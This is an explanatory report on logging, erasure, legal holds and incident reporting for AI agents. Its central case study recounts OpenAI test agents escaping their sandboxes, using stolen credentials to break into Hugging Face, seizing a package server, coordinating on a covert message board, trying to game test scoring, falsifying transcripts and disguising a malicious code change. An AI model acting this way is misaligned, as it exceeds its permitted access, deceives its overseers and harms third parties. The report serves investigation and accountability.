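An append-only log makes deletion look like tampering, so its designers have to plan for deletion before anyone writes the first entry. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in several circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has one month to respond. It can refuse if another law obliges it to keep the data, or if the data is necessary for a legal claim. An operator probably can't cite the AI Act's log rules as such an obligation until December 2027.

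The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addresses much the same problem for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines are mainly about ledgers that several parties maintain jointly, and parts of them exclude a chain that one organisation controls for itself. A transparency log with outside witnesses falls between the two, so the guidance applies mostly by analogy. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little from the April 2025 draft.

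The board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, or the lifetime of the ledger as an automatic retention period. Personal data should go onto a ledger only if the organisation can later ensure that nobody could realistically identify the person, or if the purpose requires permanent storage.

The simplest way to meet that test is to keep the content outside the log and store only a salted hash of it there. When the retention period ends, the operator erases the record and its salt. The board treats the hash as personal data while the salt exists. Once the salt is gone, nobody should be able to connect the hash to the original unless the salt was leaked or someone breaks the hash function. The guidance is not entirely consistent, since one passage recommends keyed hashes as proof that a record exists, while a later one advises against putting hashed personal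 data on a blockchain at all.

The board is most favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. A salted SHA-256 hash isn't one, because its secrecy depends on how much an attacker can compute. The Pedersen commitment is. With the record expressed as a number $m$, a random number $s$, and public values $g$, $h$ and $p$, it is

$$C = g^{m} h^{s} \pmod p$$

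For every other possible record $m'$, some $s'$ gives the same $C$, so once the operator erases $m$ and $s$, the value left in the log fits every record equally well. However, anyone who can solve a hard mathematical problem, perhaps with a future quantum computer, could find $s'$ and pass off a different record as the original. This tradeoff suits a registry that deletes its records after a year or two, because their contents must stay private even after nobody needs the proof.

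**Destroying the decryption key** works when the log contains encrypted records, as Sello's does. The encrypted text stays, but nobody can read it without the key. Sello encrypts all of an owner's receipts to one key, so destroying it would erase the owner's whole history. To delete single records, each needs its own key, and the operator has to remove that key from its backups too. The board warns that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the ledger is kept indefinitely. Anyone who had kept a copy of the log could then read the deleted records.

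A registry can also **expire whole segments**, as certificate logs do when they split by year. The operator deletes every entry in an old segment and keeps only its final signed root. An owner who saved a receipt and its inclusion proof can still prove that the receipt was there. Unlike the other methods, this removes the metadata as well as the content, but the operator can't use it to meet one person's deletion request on time. It also keeps some entries longer than planned, because the operator can't delete a segment until its newest entry has been kept for the minimum period. With a six-month minimum, an entry from 1 January would stay for 18 months in a yearly segment, or seven months in a monthly one.

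**Redactable structures** allow finer deletion. In the eight-receipt tree, the operator could erase receipt 3 and keep its hash, $h_3$. The proofs for the other receipts would still work because they use only hashes. The same method works for fields within a record. If the operator salts and hashes each field of the refund separately, then combines the hashes, it can later erase the customer's number and its salt, and others can still check the amount and date. Some designs use a "chameleon" hash, which lets the holder of a secret key replace an entry without changing its hash. This makes erasure easy, but it also lets the key holder alter entries undetected, which a tamper-evident log is meant to prevent. Splitting the key among several organisations would help, though erasing the field and leaving a visible gap seems safer.

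| Method | Can it erase one person's record? | What stays in the log | How it fares under the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content outside, with a commitment | Yes | The commitment and metadata | Best, especially if perfectly hiding |
| Key destruction | Yes, with a key for each record | Encrypted text and metadata | Weak if the log is permanent |
| Expiring segments | No, only everyone's at once | The final root | Good for storage limits, poor for individual requests |
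| Erasing salted fields | Yes | Hashes of the erased fields, and the other fields | Good if the other fields don't identify the person |
| Chameleon hash | Yes | The replacement entry | Meets the request if everyone updates their copy, but undermines the evidence |

Metadata is the main weakness of most of these methods. Even after an operator erases the contents of a Sello receipt, a retailer that kept the access token can still link the receipt to a customer. The board applies retention periods to such identifiers, so the retailer would also have to delete its copy of the token. The most practical design probably combines monthly segments with commitments whose contents the operator can erase sooner.

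Copies are harder to deal with because monitors download public logs in full, and nobody can be sure that a stranger has deleted a copy. The board expects organisations to plan for deleting copies that other parties hold. An organisation can arrange this by contract in a closed registry, but not in a public one. Apart from a commitment and as little metadata as possible, a public log should therefore contain nothing that would need erasing later.

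Correcting a mistake is easier than erasing it. The board accepts that a later entry cancelling the earlier one can sometimes be enough to correct it, even though both remain visible.

An erasure rule gives a dishonest operator an excuse to destroy evidence, so the registry should record the date of each deletion, the rule that justified it and the person who approved it, but not the deleted content. The operator also can't erase records early on its own if an outsider holds them.

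### Suspending deletion after an incident

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a dispute or investigation. In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise a party that then lets its records expire. The GDPR accommodates holds by exempting data needed for legal claims from erasure. It also lets people ask a company to keep their data if they need it for a claim, even when the company no longer needs it.

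For agents, the hold should start when somebody reports an incident, without waiting for lawyers. In the example with a 120-day mean and 183 days of logs, people discover about 6% of all harms during the last 30 days before deletion. The evidence still exists in those cases, but it would disappear while the company was deciding what to do. A registry could handle a report like this:

1. The person reporting gives the task reference or, if they don't have it, the account and approximate time.
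2. The registry holder freezes the matching records, then follows their links to sub-agents, earlier tasks and the sources of any memory notes.
3. It notifies the operator and each receiver involved, and they confirm what they have frozen with a record count and a hash.
4. A reviewer confirms, narrows or lifts the hold within a fixed time, such as two weeks.
5. When the case closes, the ordinary deletion schedule resumes.

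The second step would have saved the October chat in the refund example only if the shop had noticed the error by 8 November. A hold can't recover deleted records, so it can't make up for a retention period that is too short.

The hold should also cover more than the log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the information investigators may request, including system documentation and activity logs. If the developer withdraws the model version a week after the report, investigators may have a complete record of the agent's inputs but be unable to run them again.

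Without the review in the fourth step, anyone could force a rival's records to be kept indefinitely by filing a false report. A hold with no limits can also cover the records of millions of uninvolved people, as happened when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' deleted chats. Limiting each hold to particular tasks, accounts and dates would exclude most of those people's records, if the records include the references needed to find them.

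## Using the records in an investigation: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. By 4 August, fifteen American state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the intrusion, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts of the intrusion, so it is probably the best-documented case of AI agents causing harm, and a good one for testing what registries could add.

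### How two companies found they had the same incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents escaped, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and got into Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's August technical report says the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

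Hugging Face cut off the attacker's access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but says the company didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its infrastructure. Its staff traced the agents' files to a user's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and found Hugging Face credentials there. On 20 July they reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out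 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only through this contact with Hugging Face.

The match therefore depended on shared credentials, a hostname and an outside account. No agent identifier or task reference linked the two companies' records.

### Who held which evidence

| Holder | Records | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own platform | Whose agents these were, and what they wanted |
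| Hugging Face, by recovery | Partial agent logs from an outside sandbox | Anything the agents did elsewhere, and most of their reasons |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts with their reasoning, messages between agents, and security alerts | Much of what happened inside Hugging Face |
| Organization 1 | Files and credentials in one user's account | Which agent had put them there |

The agents worked from a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions from these logs and matches them with the platform's own logs. Hugging Face's most detailed evidence was therefore an external record, but only because the agents had left it on a third party's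 machine.

The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but the agents spent only two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face had to correct its wording about the duration, and notes that the length of an incident determines which logs investigators need to examine.

Hugging Face had better evidence of the agents' actions than of their motives. Its timeline describes a single agent trying to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI's transcripts showed that about 700 agents had taken part. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scoring software, which they believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.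 OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A log of actions could not have revealed that mistaken belief, although the agents' written reasoning isn't conclusive either. OpenAI's report still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find solutions.

### Warnings that went no further

OpenAI had relevant records before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a server that supplied software packages, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

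The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. A new message board appeared on the replacement server on 8 July.

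Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. One reason they didn't may be how the company classified them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood even the July intrusion mainly as a security problem. A security team may reasonably feel reassured when it traces strange traffic to an internal test, but a team worried about what the agents were trying to do would still be worried.

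OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It has published no test of this claim, and the June alert also reached people who could have acted. A more important change may be the accompanying rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

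### The outside review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

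The hardest part was finding out how much of the record was missing. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the transcripts for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

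For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, for any ExploitGym transcript from those days that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated its test with the larger set:

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
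| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that those transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity. Some transcripts ended early. Others had gaps because the agents' environments had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent transcript entries and the agents' memory of them. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending.

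This test is worth copying because it uses one record to measure the gaps in another. *Mandato* outlines a plan for a similar check, comparing a gateway's log with outside services' records. One weakness of METR's version is that agents also communicated outside the board, though METR thinks those exchanges were a small minority.

The larger set also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently as small tests.

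The transcripts also lacked a basic field. They gave approximate start and end times, but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If action $i$ happened at time $t_i$ and action $j$ at $t_j$, the estimate for an action $k$ between them is

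$$t_k = t_i + \frac{k-i}{j-i}\,(t_j - t_i)$$

To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together and the estimates are least accurate where there are few of them. Recording the time of each action would have taken only a few extra bytes per action and made the estimates unnecessary.

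METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which it describes as generous, but state authorities can compel disclosure. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that California's had done the same by early October.

### The cost of reading logs at scale

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one and more than 160 working years to read all 1,300.

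METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents went through the whole set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The credits cost roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

These AI readers were fast but unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly.

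The AI readers' judgement was also a problem. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given the change an innocent-looking description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second to check, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the intrusion, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that its readers had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

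The number of working Hugging Face credentials the agents discovered remains unsettled. METR counts two and OpenAI counts 14, though both date the discovery to about 09:40 UTC on 10 July.

Hugging Face had the opposite difficulty. The safeguards on the hosted models it first tried couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked requests full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It says that the analysis took hours instead of days and that using its own machines kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. METR met similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. An investigator who can't run a capable model independently may need help from the company under investigation, so a registry should arrange its own means of reading the records before an incident.

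### Which delays a registry would have shortened

The published accounts mention no external registry for these agents. The table measures the main delays and suggests what might have shortened each.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the alert on 27 June to the breach on 11 July | 14 days | Staff let the test continue | A firm rule about when to stop |
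| From the breach to the cut-off on 13 July | About 2.5 days | Hugging Face took time to detect and stop the agents | Faster alerts, or receipts that someone read |
| From the cut-off to the match on 20 July | 7 days | Each company held only part of the evidence | A search of OpenAI's outputs, or an earlier exchange of clues |
| From METR's first visit on 29 July to nearly complete data on 15 August | 17 days | OpenAI's first selection missed most of the activity | An outside copy that METR could search |

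No registry design would have shortened the first delay much, because OpenAI already had the evidence and had interpreted some of it correctly. An outside holder could have helped only if it had received the alert and had the authority to question the decision.

**Receipts signed by the receiver** would have been least useful for identifying OpenAI. Figuera's receipts go to the owner of the credential. Because the agents were using stolen credentials, the receipts would have pointed to the users those credentials were stolen from. Once the agents had Hugging Face's production credentials, some receipts would have pointed back to Hugging Face.

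Receipts might still have given early warning of the breach. The agents shared the users' credentials with each other about 19 hours before it. If those users had received receipts for requests they hadn't made, one of them could have revoked a credential or warned Hugging Face. Most of those hours fell on a Friday, so the users would have had time to react. But somebody would have had to notice the receipts, and Cloudflare failed to notice twelve unauthorised certificates over eighteen months. The agents had 14 credentials available, so revoking one would probably not have stopped them.

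**Agent identifiers** have a similar weakness. An agent that isn't supposed to have internet access has no reason to have a public identifier, and one that works through somebody else's machine can operate without its identifier. Many agents inside OpenAI shared one credential for the package server until early July, so receipts from that server couldn't have been used to tell them apart.

**An output registry** could have shortened the third delay the most. The scripts that Hugging Face recovered were largely model outputs. If OpenAI had kept a searchable store that included its internal tests, Hugging Face could have submitted a long, distinctive script and received a match within hours. Coverage would have had the same gaps as it does for images. Hugging Face would have had to query every major developer, and it would have found nothing if the model had been run privately. Nobody has tried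 matching agents' commands this way. The EU's marking code concerns content that reaches the public, so its optional registries would probably not cover an internal test.

A simpler remedy would have been to share the clues sooner. The 16 July disclosure names neither the hostname nor the Organization 1 account. If Hugging Face had the hostname by then, sending it to OpenAI could have saved up to four days. A registry could compare such clues automatically, using keyed hashes, for example, to keep them secret from outsiders.

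A gateway offers less protection than it seems to, because agents can take it over. In this intrusion they took control of the package server, one of the few approved routes out of the sandboxes. By 19 July they also had administrator access to the system that held their messages, which OpenAI didn't copy until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out. This is a strong argument for witnesses, because hashes stored outside OpenAI before 19 July would have shown whether anyone had changed the older messages. Witnesses are usually proposed as a safeguard against a dishonest operator, but here the agents could have rewritten the operator's records.

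As for the last delay, even a witnessed count of the agents' runs would have shown METR on its first day that 285 transcripts were a small part of the whole. A full copy at an outside registry would have let METR run the simple search itself, but it would also have given another organisation the stolen credentials, instructions for the attack and OpenAI's trade secrets. An encrypted copy that opened only after an incident would be safer, as long as the agents couldn't reach its keys.

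### From sequence to cause

A reconstructed timeline gives the order of events, but an earlier event didn't necessarily cause a later one. To test whether an event was a cause, investigators ask what would have happened without it.

OpenAI mostly answered by comparing groups. In its own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. This makes it likely that unsolvable tasks led agents to use the board. The comparison isn't conclusive, because agents may also have worked longer on these tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined more often.

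OpenAI also ran a new test with a changed agent setup. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of a public product reduced its tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of tasks, but it concerns agents in general, so it can't show whether a particular action on 11 July mattered.

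For that, an investigator would replay the recorded run with one step changed. Mahale shows how easily such a replay can mislead, using an artificial chain of four steps whose causes are known in advance. Each step chooses 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 have no influence on the outcome. Step 2 stands for looking something up, and step 4 for a tool call that copies step 2's choice nine times out of ten. The outcome is

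$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_4$$

where $a_2$ and $a_4$ are the choices at those steps. In the recorded run both were 1, so $y = 1$. The investigator makes one step choose again, many times over, and measures the average change in $y$. The later steps can either choose afresh as well or reuse the random numbers from the recorded run.

| Step | True role | Change if later steps choose afresh | Change if they reuse the recorded random numbers |
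|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first method can't distinguish step 1, which did nothing, from step 2, which decided the outcome. Restarting from step 1 also reruns step 2, so the method attributes step 2's effect to step 1. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain.

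The second method clears both idle steps, but it can also clear a step that contributed to the harm. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of step 2. Changing step 2 then moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, so the total stays the same. The measured effect is exactly zero even though step 2's direct effect is 0.25, so a zero result doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

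Methods can also give different results because they define blame differently. Mahale compared the second method with Shah's earlier rule, which selects the last step at which the outcome could still change. The two selected different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule always selected the tool call, while Mahale's method usually selected the lookup. In the Hugging Face case, this resembles the choice between blaming the agent that found the credentials and the agent that used them. An investigator should state which meaning of "cause" a finding uses.

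Replay requires the model version and settings, the random numbers behind each choice, and every reply from a tool. Few operators keep the last two. The same settings can also produce different outputs. Mahale cites an experiment in which a model with its randomness turned off gave 80 different answers to one prompt across 1,000 runs, because the load on the server affected the arithmetic. Special software removed the differences, but a replay is still valid only on the same hardware and software.

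Mahale tested the methods only on artificial examples. The planned experiment on a live system, which would compare ordinary logs with the true causes of decisions, hasn't been run because no suitable system was available. Replay wasn't possible in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

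### Dividing responsibility among hundreds of agents

Removing one of the 700 agents might have changed nothing, because another could have taken its place. Several agents reproduced each other's discoveries within hours. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution laundering" for deliberately spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one appears necessary. METR's account does not indicate that these agents divided the work to avoid blame, but investigators would have much the same difficulty showing that any one agent was necessary.

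Sardianos and colleagues measure an agent's effect by suppressing it in a replay while the others remain free to react:

$$v(X) = P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm} \mid X \text{ suppressed})$$

If another agent steps in, $v(X)$ is close to zero. The investigator then repeats the replay with some of the other agents fixed to their recorded actions. If suppressing $X$ now prevents the harm, $X$ counts as a cause, and the investigator also reports how many other agents had to be fixed.

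A second number compares the effect of removing all the agents, $v(A)$, with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a} v(a)}{v(A)}$$

Suppose three agents are involved. If each could have caused the harm alone, removing one would not prevent it, so each $v(a)$ is 0 and $\rho = 1$. If the harm needed all three, removing any one would prevent it, so each $v(a)$ is 1 and $\rho = -2$. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the group caused the harm, although no single member was necessary.

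Sardianos and colleagues also divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could be removed. It gives each agent a third in both of these examples, so the shares alone don't distinguish three interchangeable agents from three indispensable ones. A report should therefore give $\rho$ beside them. Sardianos and colleagues keep accountability separate from both numbers and assign it to the people or companies behind the agents, according to what each could have foreseen and controlled. For the July intrusion, that would mean examining the decision on 27 June as much as any agent's actions.

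HANSARD is a design that nobody has built or tested. It would record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation from outside the agents' control, and number the entries so that any gaps are visible. The numbering covers only channels that the operator has listed, and nobody at OpenAI had listed a package server as a way for agents to communicate. The recorder would probably still have captured the messages as tool calls, but without labelling them as communication between agents. Replaying hundreds of agents many times could also be very expensive, and Sardianos and colleagues leave that cost as an open question.

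They also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence. An ordinary narrative built from logs supports only hypotheses. A sealed record with proof that it is complete supports a description of what was recorded. A claim about causes requires replays as well, and naming a responsible party requires independent records from separate organisations. No investigation can support a stronger conclusion than the operator prepared for in advance.

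These rules seem too strict for the Hugging Face intrusion, since they would treat everything published about it as a hypothesis because nobody had sealed the records beforehand. There is good evidence about whose agents were involved. Two companies with different interests found the same credentials, hostname and account in separate records, and OpenAI accepted responsibility when it could have stayed silent. The rules are better suited to more detailed claims, such as which agent mattered most or what the agents were after, where the published accounts rely on incomplete transcripts and on AI readers that made mistakes.

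## Reporting incidents to databases and regulators

Few incidents are investigated as thoroughly as the July intrusion. Most leave at most a report, and many are never reported. Someone has to notice a problem, judge it worth reporting and write it up, whereas software adds entries to a log whether or not anything has gone wrong.

A log can therefore hold evidence of harm that nobody has recognised. An auditor could find the £84 refund there months later, whereas an incident database would contain nothing about it until the shop noticed the mistake and told someone.

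An incident report can cover what happened outside the software. If an agent tells a patient the wrong dose, its log may end when the patient thanks it, and only a report written by a person will record the hospital admission. Reports can also describe near misses and combine what several companies know. But the person writing a report often has no access to the agent's log.

### Three public collections of incidents

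The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database with volunteers and staff. Anyone can submit a published account of an event, and editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. They file all accounts of the same event under one incident number.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to pick relevant stories out of a large news feed and group them into events. The OECD counts an event as an incident if harm occurred and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC, an independent project that began in 2019, also accepts controversies, such as a public row over a system that hasn't demonstrably hurt anyone.

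| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Published accounts, mostly news | News articles | Mostly news, with some research and official documents |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or a plausible route to it | Incidents and wider controversies |
| Who sorts the entries | Human editors | Mostly software | A small team and volunteers |
| Approximate size | More than 1,200 incidents by the end of 2025 | Thousands of incidents and hazards | Well over 1,000 entries |

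These totals aren't comparable, because each collection has its own rule for what counts as one event. All three also depend heavily on the press, which can publish dozens of articles about one bad answer from a famous company's chatbot but none about an overpaid refund at a lamp shop. Ezell and colleagues add that submissions are voluntary, so the entries usually lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning.

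Human editing doesn't remove the ambiguity in incident reports. In 2024, Kevin Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, along with two schemes for classifying them, and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical detail is unavoidable. Incidents can also be hard to count and date. If a faulty benefits system underpays thousands of people over several years, it is not obvious whether that is one incident or thousands, or what date to give it.

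Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how many incidents these collections miss. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish, and estimate the total from two separate catches. If one database lists $n_1$ incidents, another lists $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimate is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 200 incidents in one database, 150 in the other and 100 in common, the estimated total is 300. Together the databases contain 250 different incidents, so about 50 would be missing from both. But the formula assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, and many of their entries come from the same newspapers. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A better test would be to take a random sample of harmful actions that auditors had found in operators' logs and count how many had ever appeared in a public report.

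Comparing collections can mislead in other ways. Pustozerova and colleagues chart the OECD's totals alongside incidents involving agents, and describe the agents' share as large. The agent figures come from a separate dataset with its own selection rules, so the chart is weak evidence about the agents' true share.

### Duties under European and Californian law

Governments can require reports of incidents that newspapers would not cover. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, both require such reports, but for rather different events.

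| | Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations |
| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls |
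| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| What the public sees | The article requires no publication | Anonymised, aggregated information once a year |

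The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident determines what providers must report, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise triggers this duty only if it causes harm. If an attacker takes over an agent and the provider stops it before anyone suffers harm, the provider has nothing to report under Article 73.

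A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, and they can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can meet them by submitting an incomplete report first and completing it later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives evidence only limited protection. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it could retrain the model the same day it notifies them. The rule also covers only changes to the system, which arguably don't include letting a log expire on schedule.

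Sources disagree about whether the duty applies yet. The published text of Article 73 gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which Pustozerova and colleagues and Digital Policy Alert's timeline both follow. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead gives the same postponed dates as for the log rules, December 2027 and August 2028, in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The later dates are more convincing because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the regulation that postponed the log rules, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, although it did not change Article 73 itself.

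The supporting guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that autumn, with a reporting template. It said it wanted to align its approach with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. Latvijas Banka's page, which postdates the July 2026 changes, still lists the guidance as a draft.

With some exceptions, reports go to the Commission's AI Office when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order such companies to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. This power is much closer to a legal hold than anything in Article 73, but the order has to arrive before the logs expire.

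Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports too, and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code of practice for these providers recognises that nobody can gather all the necessary information after the event.

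### Four items on a confidential form

SB 53's thresholds are high. A "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July 2026 intrusion fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

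A developer that has to report an event uses the official form to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to cite a log entry, model version or other evidence that a reader could check. The law requires large developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but this rule doesn't cover incident logs.

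Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, had raised the possibility of a public registry like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

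The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders will probably learn little from it, since only a handful of companies train models this large and the summary can't include details that would identify them.

Pressure to widen the law grew after the summer's incidents. OpenAI asked for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

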